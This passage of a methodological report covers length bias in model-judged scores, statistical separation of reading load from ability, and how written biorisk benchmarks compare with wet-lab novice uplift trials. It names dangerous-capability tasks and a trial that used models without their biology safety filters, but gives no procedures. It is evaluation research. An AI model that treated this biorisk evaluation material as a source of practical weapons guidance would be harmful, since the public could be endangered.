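Changing L₀ shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot change a ranking, although it can move a score across a fixed pass mark. Changing b can alter the ranking. For example, a second model with a raw score of 0.59 and answers of 1,200 characters would rank above the first model if b were above 0.03, and below it if b were lower.

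A researcher should therefore estimate b for the judge that graded the answers. The cleanest way is to take a sample of answers, double the length of each with filler, grade the original and padded versions separately, and average the change in score. Soumik's five judges differed so much that a value of b from one of them could be badly wrong for another.

### When length control overcorrects

Suppose a model writes a 1,200-character answer that scores 0.57 and a 2,400-character answer that scores 0.62. If the additional text is filler and the judge gave 0.05 for it, length control correctly lowers the second score to 0.57. If the additional text contains a correct fact worth 0.05, the model earned its 0.62, and length control removes credit for a more complete answer. The raw scores and lengths are the same in both cases, so the formula makes the same correction in both.

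A researcher can test whether a grader rewards length by deleting every sentence that doesn't help an answer meet the rubric, then grading the answer again. If an answer that first scored 0.62 still scores 0.62, the score came from its content rather than its length.

Overcorrection is likely whenever b comes from answers that differ in content as well as length. Zhao and colleagues faced this problem with Med Evidence Bench. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answer about a third of the open-ended questions. The prompt told the models to be concise, to interpret the report (with no mention of length), or to interpret it in detail. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500.

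Scores rose by an average of 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. But telling a model to be detailed also makes it include more medical content, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their figure combines the effects of length and content. The gain also differed between models. On the standardised clinical scenarios, where the question gives all the necessary information, it was 0.079 per 1,000 characters for DeepSeek and 0.042 for Qwen.

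The researchers applied the average coefficient to all ten systems they tested, subtracting 0.058 for every 1,000 characters above a reference length and adding 0.058 for every 1,000 below it. Unlike the logarithmic formula, this lowers the score by the same amount for each extra character, however long the answer is. The coefficient comes from Chinese text, so it should not be reused for English, which needs more characters to say the same thing.

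On 365 questions built from real laboratory reports, the adjustment left the ranking of the ten systems unchanged. On the 852 standardised scenarios, it changed some places, including second. These are the four systems with the highest raw scores there:

| System | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.453 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 | 0.426 |
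| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 | 0.456 |

Kimi moved from fourth to second, and Doubao fell behind both Kimi and Qwen. Before the adjustment, Kimi trailed Doubao by only 0.011, and a correction about a fifth as strong as the one applied would have put Kimi ahead. Their order was therefore fragile, whichever set of scores is more accurate. Baichuan's lead was far too large for the adjustment to erase.

The adjustment probably removed some deserved credit. The benchmark's model judge agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, which suggests that longer answers gained points mostly for content they contained. But the check covered only one model's answers to the laboratory questions and did not test whether the judge made more errors on longer answers. Zhao and colleagues rightly treat the adjusted scores as a sensitivity check.

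Length mattered less in *NoeVera* (2026), where Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues tested research assistants on 72 tasks about running language models efficiently. They used a regression to adjust every score to an answer length of 1,240 words, which changed scores by less than 0.01 and did not change any rankings.

Some of the advantage of long answers in Med Evidence Bench may come from how the questions were written. The rubrics for the laboratory reports gave points for naming a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the task in the prompts was only to interpret the case. Longer answers are more likely to mention a guideline, while a concise model may lose points for leaving out one it could have cited. Asking for the source in the prompt would fix this better than subtracting marks for length.

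## Separating language demands from ability with statistics

Length control adjusts a score for how much a model wrote, and researchers can try a similar adjustment for how much it had to read. Sometimes this is their only option, as when a benchmark's questions are secret or too specialised to rewrite but thousands of models' results are available. Researchers can use statistics to estimate the effect of reading from those results. This takes much less work than paired rewrites but needs stronger assumptions, because nobody has changed the reading while keeping the rest of the question the same.

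### What scores have in common

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between test scores. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the tests may depend on something they share, which statisticians call a factor. For each test,

score = loading × factor + remainder,

with scores and factors measured in standard deviations. The loading is how closely the test follows the factor. The remainder is everything peculiar to that test, including random error. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and share nothing else, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The researcher works backwards from a table of correlations to the factors that would best reproduce it, and then names each factor by looking at which tests have high loadings.

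In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied this method to 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Comprehension explained 33% of the differences between models, and the other two explained 31% and 17%. The paper's table lists the 31% under language modelling, but the loadings suggest that it belongs to reasoning.

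The comprehension factor seems to capture more than reading. Summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage both had high loadings on it, but so did WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, at 0.82. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics word problems, had a loading of only 0.04 on comprehension and 0.96 on reasoning. Word problems still require reading, but factor analysis can only detect differences between models, so reading would not affect the loadings if every model read the problems about equally well.

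The sample was also very small for the number of tasks. The three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. But a second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, produced similar factors.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected a general factor and four narrower ones, for reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That structure produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they looked for another. The structure that fitted had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and one narrower factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge.

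The "reading and writing" label is misleading, because none of the tests it covers required writing. Two were multiple-choice history tests with long passages, and the third asked models to choose between two ways of completing a sentence. Scores on the history tests correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 with scores on the subject-knowledge tests. Correlations that high make it hard to tell from the data whether a model failed a history question because it misread the passage or because it didn't know the history.

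### Why a shared factor is ambiguous

A general factor might be a real ability that helps with every test, or it might be model size, since larger models tend to do better at most things. The general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

A common format is another possible explanation. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from MMLU, which asks every question in the same four-option form. They acknowledge that similarity among the tests may have inflated the general factor. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, at least three of the four tasks that defined the language-modelling factor used the same measure of how well a model predicts text, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

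Factor analysis alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose every pair of tests in a set has a correlation of 0.81. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 fits perfectly, whether that factor is reasoning, parameter count or skill at reading long questions. The researcher needs other information, such as each model's size or its scores on tests of the same ability in a different format.

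A side demand can also lower scores without changing the correlations. If long questions lower every model's score by exactly 10 points, the differences between models stay the same, and so does every correlation. Factor analysis would not detect this loss, even though the loss could put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

Even a large set of models gives limited help in separating language demands from ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, and settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Each benchmark's own factor would include the effects of both its format and its subject matter, which cannot be separated because each benchmark has only one combination of the two. The researchers linked about 40% of the variation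 in scores to model size and about 9% to who had contributed the model. They also warn that many entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so 4,000 entries carry much less information than 4,000 independently built models would.

### Adding model size

Since size may be behind the general factor, it makes sense to include it in the analysis, as Ryan Kearns does in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He uses the results of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. In his "structured capabilities model", size influences several underlying abilities, which in turn influence the scores, and each subtask's score can include some error.

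The error term helps separate some side demands from ability. Some earlier work predicted performance by compressing scores with principal component analysis, which has no separate term for errors peculiar to one test. If a single subtask has confusing instructions, that method treats the resulting losses as part of the models' abilities, while Kearns's model can assign them to the subtask. But his model can't separate out a demand that all the subtasks share, such as the multiple-choice format used throughout his data.

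An ordinary factor analysis of the scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's analysis, which accounts for the size of the language models, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. His own comparisons weaken this conclusion. His analysis also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near 0% and 100%. When he used the transformed scores without including size, the three largest factors had almost the same shares, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The new factors also rose with model size.

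Including size improved two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. To test prediction, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of that subtask's scores and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for the method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about the order of events. The approach is promising but has not yet reliably improved prediction, and it separates ability from size rather than from reading.

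### A model with a reading term

To estimate the effect of reading, a researcher has to include reading load in the equation. Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, offers a way to do this. It uses each model's answer to each question instead of total scores, and estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every question. With a reading term added, the equation is

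logit P = ability − difficulty − g × load.

P is the probability of a correct answer, and logit P is ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 50%. The load could be the question's ADeLe level for verbal comprehension, or the number of times 50 words must be doubled to reach the question's length, so a 200-word question would have a load of 2. Each unit of load lowers logit P by g.

If a model has an ability of 1.5, a question has a difficulty of 1, and g = 0.5, then logit P at load 0 is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so P is 62%. At load 1, logit P is 0 and P is 50%. At load 2, logit P is −0.5 and P is 38%. The extra reading lowers P by 24 percentage points, although neither the model's ability nor the rest of the question has changed.

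Finding g is the hard part. If each question exists in only one version, no amount of test data can separate the effect of its reading load from its difficulty. A researcher could raise g by 0.1, lower the difficulty of every load-2 question by 0.2 and adjust the other questions to match, and every prediction would stay the same.

Rewriting even a small sample of questions solves this, because the two versions of a question have the same difficulty. In the earlier example of 300 pairs, the model got 36 questions right only in the short version and 12 only in the long one. If the short versions have load 0 and the long ones load 2, the equation gives

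g = ln(36 / 12) / 2 ≈ 0.55,

with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.88. The researcher can then apply this g to similar questions that nobody has rewritten.

Without rewriting any questions, the researcher can still compare models. Every model answers the same questions, so if one model's results fall further than another's as questions get longer, its g is probably larger. This comparison shows only the difference between the two models' g values, so values of 0.5 and 0.1 would fit exactly as well as 0.9 and 0.5.

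g probably differs between models, because some reason much less after a long prompt, and Hu and Frank found that demanding ways of asking a question usually hurt smaller models more. Using one g for every model would give too much credit to models that read well and too little to those that read poorly.

### When long questions are also hard

The remaining option is to predict each question's difficulty from other features, such as the number of reasoning steps and the knowledge required, and attribute the rest of the pattern to reading. This is the riskiest approach because hard questions are often long. Zhou and colleagues note that a question's size correlates with how difficult its designer can make it.

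Suppose reading has no effect, so g is 0, but the long questions need extra steps and have a difficulty of 2 instead of 1. The model with an ability of 1.5 gets 62% of the short questions right and 38% of the long ones, as in the example above. A researcher who overlooked the extra steps would estimate g at 0.5 and raise the model's score on the long questions to 62%. The adjustment would remove real difficulty and credit the model with problems it can't solve.

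Including the number of steps in the analysis reduces this error, but only to the extent that the step ratings are accurate. If a rater records three steps for a question that needs five, the analysis doesn't account for the difficulty added by the other two. When long questions tend to have more of these uncounted steps, the estimate of g rises, and rating the reading more accurately wouldn't correct it.

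A large g from unmodified questions is therefore a reason to rewrite some of them, but not enough to justify changing any scores. If the rewritten pairs produce a similar g, adjusting scores is much safer. If they produce a g near zero, the long questions were simply harder.

### Reporting a score at a fixed load

Once a researcher has a trustworthy g for each model, the adjusted score is the one the equation predicts when every question has the same load. The calculation replaces each question's load with the chosen value, works out the probability of a correct answer and averages over the questions. The choice of load can decide the ranking, as it does for these two invented models on questions with a difficulty of 1:

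| Model | Ability | g | Load 0 | Load 1 | Load 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| D | 1.2 | 0.1 | 55% | 52% | 50% |

Model C is better at the target ability, but Model D is the better choice for work with long documents. A single adjusted score would hide this, so a report should also state the chosen load, the g for each model with its interval, and the unadjusted score. A low load makes sense for a test of pure calculation, while the load for legal work should match the documents that lawyers use. The load should also lie within the range of the test questions, because the data don't show how a model would do on questions twice as long as the longest one.

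### The MMLU audit

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used the answers of 1,000 openly available models to estimate the difficulty of all 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They then tried to predict difficulty from nine features of the text, including the depth of reasoning it seems to require, the distance between grammatically linked words and the share of words that are names.

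Word count, a separate baseline that was not among the nine features, predicted only 0.6% of the variation in difficulty, and adding a readability formula raised this to 0.9%. The nine features predicted 3.3%. A neural network that processed the whole question and its answer options predicted 12.7%, so most of what makes an MMLU question hard doesn't seem to be visible in its text.

Length still entered the main analysis indirectly, because one of the nine features counts words that stand for operations or objects in the reasoning, and this count has a correlation of 0.985 with the number of tokens. When Paquin and Jain removed the part of their reasoning features that length could predict, their main comparison between subjects barely changed.

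Longer MMLU questions are hardly any harder on average, so a correction based on length alone would probably change scores little. Reading demands could still lower scores, because the longer questions may happen to ask for easier facts, which could offset the effect. Among science and mathematics questions, those with more distance between grammatically linked words were harder, which might be a sign of such an effect. The pattern was almost absent in other subjects, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing nine features.

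The paper gives fairly weak evidence for its larger claim that MMLU mainly measures the recall of facts instead of reasoning. Models' abilities in science and mathematics had a correlation of 0.965 with their abilities in the other subjects, so the two differ only slightly. Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 22% were not among the 50 best at science and mathematics. But random groups of subjects of a similar size gave almost the same figure, 22.4%, so this mismatch doesn't show that MMLU mixes two separate abilities.

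The part of the audit closest to the reading equation tests whether stronger models lose more as questions require deeper reasoning. At first they seemed to, with a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and the slope of its results against reasoning depth. Most of this correlation came from guessing, which leaves a weak model's score little room to fall.

The same problem would affect an estimate of g. Suppose that g is 0.5 for two models with abilities of 1.5 and −0.5, and that both guess when they don't know the answer to a four-option question of difficulty 1. As load rises from 0 to 2, expected accuracy falls from 72% to 53% for the stronger model and from 39% to 31% for the weaker one. An analyst who ignored guessing would estimate g at 0.40 for the stronger model and 0.18 for the weaker one, and would wrongly conclude that weaker models are less sensitive to reading load.

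Paquin and Jain dealt with this by building the 25% floor into their equation. A model of average ability then lost 0.30 on the logit scale for each standard deviation of reasoning depth, and a model one unit higher in ability lost about 0.39. Replacing depth with reading load would give a reading model in which g depends on ability.

Their estimates still need caution because the equation gives each question its own difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply success on the question rises with ability. If these values can vary freely, they could absorb both effects. Unless the researchers fixed them beforehand, the 0.30 and the extra 0.09 depend partly on assumptions the researchers made before seeing the answers.

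### How many models are enough

Item response theory was built for exams with perhaps a few dozen questions and thousands of test-takers. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions than there are models to test. Standard methods also often assume that abilities follow a bell curve, but models tend to fall into clusters, such as several sizes of the same product.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation tools on simulated answers. They ran 18,000 different set-ups, using realistic question difficulties and model abilities from six benchmarks. Because they had chosen the true values, they could check how well each tool recovered them. Traditional tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster tools could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models or when abilities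 didn't follow a bell curve.

These warnings apply at least as strongly to the reading equation, because a reading term adds another quantity to estimate and a separate g for each model adds many more. The MMLU audit has an unusually large sample of 1,000 models, and the difficulties estimated from two random halves of it had a correlation of 0.99. But those models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. The two halves share many families, so their difficulties would agree even if difficulties were different for other kinds of models.

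### Estimating ability from one model's results

ADeLe doesn't need a large sample of models. Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's abilities from its own answers and the demand levels GPT-4o assigned to every question, so the estimates stay the same when new models appear. They point out that factors, by contrast, depend on which models and tests are included, which is why Burnell's group found different factors from Ilić and Gignac in studies only months apart.

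To estimate a model's knowledge of natural sciences, for example, the researchers group questions by their level on the natural science scale and drop any that have a higher level on another scale. A question at level 4 for natural science is kept if its verbal comprehension level is 3, but dropped if it is 5. They then calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

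For Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, this rule kept about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. The model answered 62% of the retained questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would push that percentage below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each level would not change. Unlike a plain percentage, the ability score is mostly independent of the mix of easy and hard questions.

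The method also separates abilities that a single general factor would merge. Among the 15 models studied, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models that reason at length before answering scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning.

The selection rule limits the effect of reading but does not remove it. It drops a question only if another demand is higher than the one being measured, so a question at level 4 for both natural science and verbal comprehension still counts. A model that knows the science but can't follow text at level 4 would fail that question, and the method would underestimate its science ability. The estimate also depends on accurate ratings, and the verbal comprehension ratings were among the less consistent.

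A researcher testing the effect of reading could use a stricter rule that keeps only questions whose comprehension and attention levels are at least one below the level of the target scale. If the model's estimated ability rises, reading demands were probably lowering the estimate. But the original rule already discards about three-quarters of the questions in the Llama example, and a stricter one might leave too few for a reliable curve on scales with few demanding questions, such as verbal expression.

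## What written tests of dangerous capabilities measure

Having someone try to make a biological weapon with a model's help would be unsafe, so developers mostly use written questions to test whether the model could help. Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI companies' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

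The main tests differ a great deal in what the model has to read and write:

| Test | What the model reads | What it must produce | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology part) | A short question and four options | One letter | A program |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | A laboratory problem, often with an image, and a list of statements | Every correct statement | A program |
| LAB-Bench protocol questions | A published procedure with an error planted in it, and options | One option | A program |
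| Long-form threat questions | An open-ended planning task | A long written plan | Experts or a model judge with a rubric |
| ABC-Bench | Instructions, documentation and the output of software tools | A working program or DNA design | A program that checks the product |

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Ho and Berg find that many of its questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because its designers wanted to help researchers make models forget hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative, since its questions concern practical problems in virology and the answers are not on the internet. They doubt that the planted errors in LAB-Bench resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

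WMDP requires little reading and almost no writing, so neither is likely to lower a modern model's score much. Its answer options, however, inflate scores.

### Clues in the answer options

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about dangerous biology from models' training text and needed to test whether the models lacked that knowledge. WMDP was a poor fit because always choosing the longest option gets 46% of its biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

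The researchers then gave three other models the options without the questions, and the models still scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so the models were probably using the same clues in the options. Memory of leaked questions is a less likely explanation, because the highest-scoring model's reported knowledge cutoff is three months before WMDP's release.

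O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868. Their totals imply that the three models could answer 27% to 34% of the remaining questions from the options alone, so the filtered set still contains a few clues.

To see what clues do to a score, suppose that a model can answer 40 of 100 questions from clues and gets all of those right. If it scores 70%, it got 30 of the other 60 right:

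score on the rest = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50.

With four options per question, the usual correction for guessing would lower that 50% to 33%.

Real models don't use every clue. One of the researchers' own models, a fairly small one trained on unfiltered text, scored 52.8% on the whole test, 73.3% on the clue questions and 43.2% on the rest. The formula would have given 31% on the rest, because it counts every clue question as correct. It is therefore safer to run the model on the filtered questions than to subtract an assumed share.

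Using the clues also seems to take some knowledge of biology. A model trained on text that had gone through the stricter filter scored 24 points lower than the model trained on unfiltered text on the clue questions, but only 9 points lower on the others. A model that knows some biology can dismiss an implausible statement without seeing the question. Removing the clue questions therefore removes some evidence of real knowledge as well as guesswork.

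O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without listing the answer options. For 1,076 questions that make sense without a list, they calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on this version.

Clues matter less for the strongest models. A model that scores 90% on the full set must answer at least 85% of the filtered questions correctly, even if it gets every clue question right. Its high score is therefore mostly genuine, though it measures only recall of facts.

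### Selecting every correct statement

Guessing is much less likely to succeed on VCT. In the answer format that Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the model sees four to ten statements and has to pick out all the true ones. A blind guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

This form can turn a modest difference in accuracy on each statement into a large difference in the score, as with the ten sums. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the leading model in the original VCT study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, the model would have judged about 87% of individual statements correctly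 and the virologists about 78%. Both scores are correct, but "twice as good as a virologist" would be a poor summary of the comparison.

Each question also describes the problem, includes the necessary details and lists possible causes. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about the test, adds that the test covers only a single question and answer. In a laboratory, a person with a failed experiment would have to notice what went wrong, decide which details to mention and ask again if the first suggestion didn't work.

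### Plans and finished products

Long-form threat questions require the model to write a plan instead of choosing from listed answers. This removes the clues that listed answers give, but it requires much more writing. All the problems of grading long answers apply, and outsiders can rarely check for them because developers keep the questions and rubrics private.

Ho and Berg cite a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan. Anthropic set its level of concern at five times the score of people with only the internet, who scored about 25%. That puts the threshold at about 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores. Some secrecy is reasonable for such a test, but publishing the range would reveal little that is dangerous.

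In their virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave the human participants the key published paper, while models working alone had to find the literature themselves, so the reading differed between test-takers. The researchers also scored refusals as zero, which mixes a model's willingness to help with its ability.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) grades what a model makes instead of grading prose. An AI agent, a model that can use software tools over many steps, designs DNA fragments that would join into a given sequence, completes a more sensitive DNA design task, or writes a script for a laboratory robot. A program checks the result, for example whether the script runs and moves the right volumes of liquid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks on the robot task in all ten runs.

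Answering in code suits the robot task because the robot runs on code. In the DNA design tasks, the code requirement partly tests a skill separate from DNA design, at least for people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand, and that having to write code may have lowered their human experts' scores.

They also tested some scripts in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a robot that joined pieces of DNA, while a person supplied photographs of the equipment and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model succeeded more often than in the simulated version of the task, and the researchers suspect this was because it had to fix its script until it ran, whereas in the simulation it didn't always check its work. The simulation may therefore have understated the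 model's practical ability. But three attempts are very few, and a method that worked only 29% of the time would still have about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The robot experiment shows what a model can do when a machine handles the liquids. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people do laboratory work by hand in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

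The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

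Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference falls just short of statistical significance.

So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. With the low rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks, including pipetting and measuring RNA, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

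The group with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The study by Zhang and colleagues provides a comparison on written tasks, using models from roughly the same generation. Its 57 novices answered biology questions and did design and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest task.

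| Outcome | With models, compared with internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on eight sets of written and coding tasks | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Success on a typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. The possible improvement depends on the success rate without a model. A group that starts at 5% can improve fourfold by reaching 20%. In the laboratory, 55.3% of people grew cells without a model, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. Different starting rates may explain some of the difference between 4.16 and 1.42. Still, the two intervals barely touch, and models clearly helped less in practice than people had expected from the written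 results. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

### Newer trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials involving human participants. These include the trial by Hong and colleagues and two laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, that were too small to support firm conclusions.

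The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a more recent trial that returned to written plans. A small number of novices had five hours to plan a hypothetical biological threat, using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Experts helped write a rubric with 14 areas that a workable plan should cover. The comparison can show whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available, but not how much either model helps compared with the internet. Nobody tested the plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the trial leaves out laboratory skill, access to materials and whether the procedures would work. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

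The laboratory result therefore describes models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about models from late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes when helping with the same tasks.

### Missing skills or distorted scores

Written test results might differ from laboratory results because written tests leave out hands-on skill. In that case, the scores would fairly measure what models know, but it would be a mistake to use them to predict what novices can do. Alternatively, the text of the tests might distort the scores.

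Reading load cannot explain the gap between high test scores and low laboratory success, because wordy questions lower scores. If long questions hid some of the models' knowledge, the true gap would be even larger. Only text effects that raise scores, such as the clues in WMDP, could help explain the gap. But VCT's answer format makes lucky guesses rare, and models also did well on ABC-Bench, which has no answer options. Inflated scores therefore explain at most a small part of it.

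There is better evidence that hands-on skill was missing. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. People with models also got further through the steps than people without them, but they didn't finish the whole sequence more often.

But poor manual skill alone does not explain the results. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful technique. Assembling DNA starts with choosing the right fragments and chemicals on a computer, before any lab work, and the models often gave wrong answers at this step. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones about as often as people without models.

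Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may describe the same problem vaguely and leave out a detail that matters. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown the model what they couldn't describe.

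The evidence thus favours the view that written tests leave out parts of the task rather than distort the scores. But they leave out the conversation between a novice and a model as well as the hands-on laboratory work, and neither trial can show how much each omission matters. One way to find out would be to give models the same laboratory problem in two versions, one in an expert's words with a list of possible causes and one as a novice actually typed it. If models did much worse on the novice's version, the benchmark's clear wording would partly explain the high scores.

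Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that the role of hands-on skill has been exaggerated and reports that newer models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. A novice given accurate guidance might still fail to carry out the procedure.

### Epoch AI's critique and SecureBio's answer

Ho and Berg made a large part of this argument before the laboratory results existed. They wrote that a low score on a biology test is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because tests almost never capture the complications of real work. Models had already reached the top of most public tests. The other tests were described in too little detail for outsiders to judge, and few of them addressed the strongest reasons for doubt, which are that making a weapon takes physical skill and a well-equipped laboratory.

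They still thought that sceptics probably overstate the importance of physical skill, and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out the danger. They also expected laboratory trials to leave doubts, because a trial that provides a stocked laboratory removes an obstacle that an attacker would face, but may also be shorter than a real attempt and involve less determined people.

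SecureBio, the organisation behind VCT and ABC-Bench, answers this kind of criticism in general terms, without naming Epoch AI. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. It compares tests of models to experiments on cells in drug research, which are cheaper than trials on patients but yield less information. SecureBio has an interest in defending such tests, but it lists their weaknesses at length, including leaked answers and poor links to real harm.

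Cost is central to SecureBio's case for written tests. It estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large trial. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), reports a smaller difference. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while the written tests VCT and LAB-Bench cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But written tests are cheap to repeat, and trials are slow enough that four new leading models came out during this one. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with written tests for each model in between.

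SecureBio agrees with Ho and Berg that a low score can help rule out a danger, provided that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Side demands matter most here, because reading load or an awkward answer format can produce a low score that people would wrongly find reassuring. The harder disagreement is about how useful tests are once models pass them. Ho and Berg think a high score can establish little, while SecureBio wants to make high scores more informative by linking them to trials.

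It proposes identifying where bad advice caused participants to fail and writing test questions about those points. If people in the laboratory failed because a model chose the wrong DNA fragments, testers could check whether a newer model chooses the right ones. Using the participants' own messages as the questions would also restore the vague wording that expert-written tests leave out. The idea is sensible but unproven, and a single trial with nine people completing the core tasks provides little data for calibrating it.

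The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw the laboratory results and one another's estimates. Respondents also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, so they expected the risk to increase by less than the laboratory effect.

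### When clear writing is part of the danger

Throughout a test of biological knowledge, skill at explaining is a side demand. That changes if the claim is that a model can help a novice, because a novice has to understand the advice before using it. An extension of the toy formula shows how much this could matter:

P(novice succeeds) = P(advice is right) × P(novice understands it) × P(novice carries it out).

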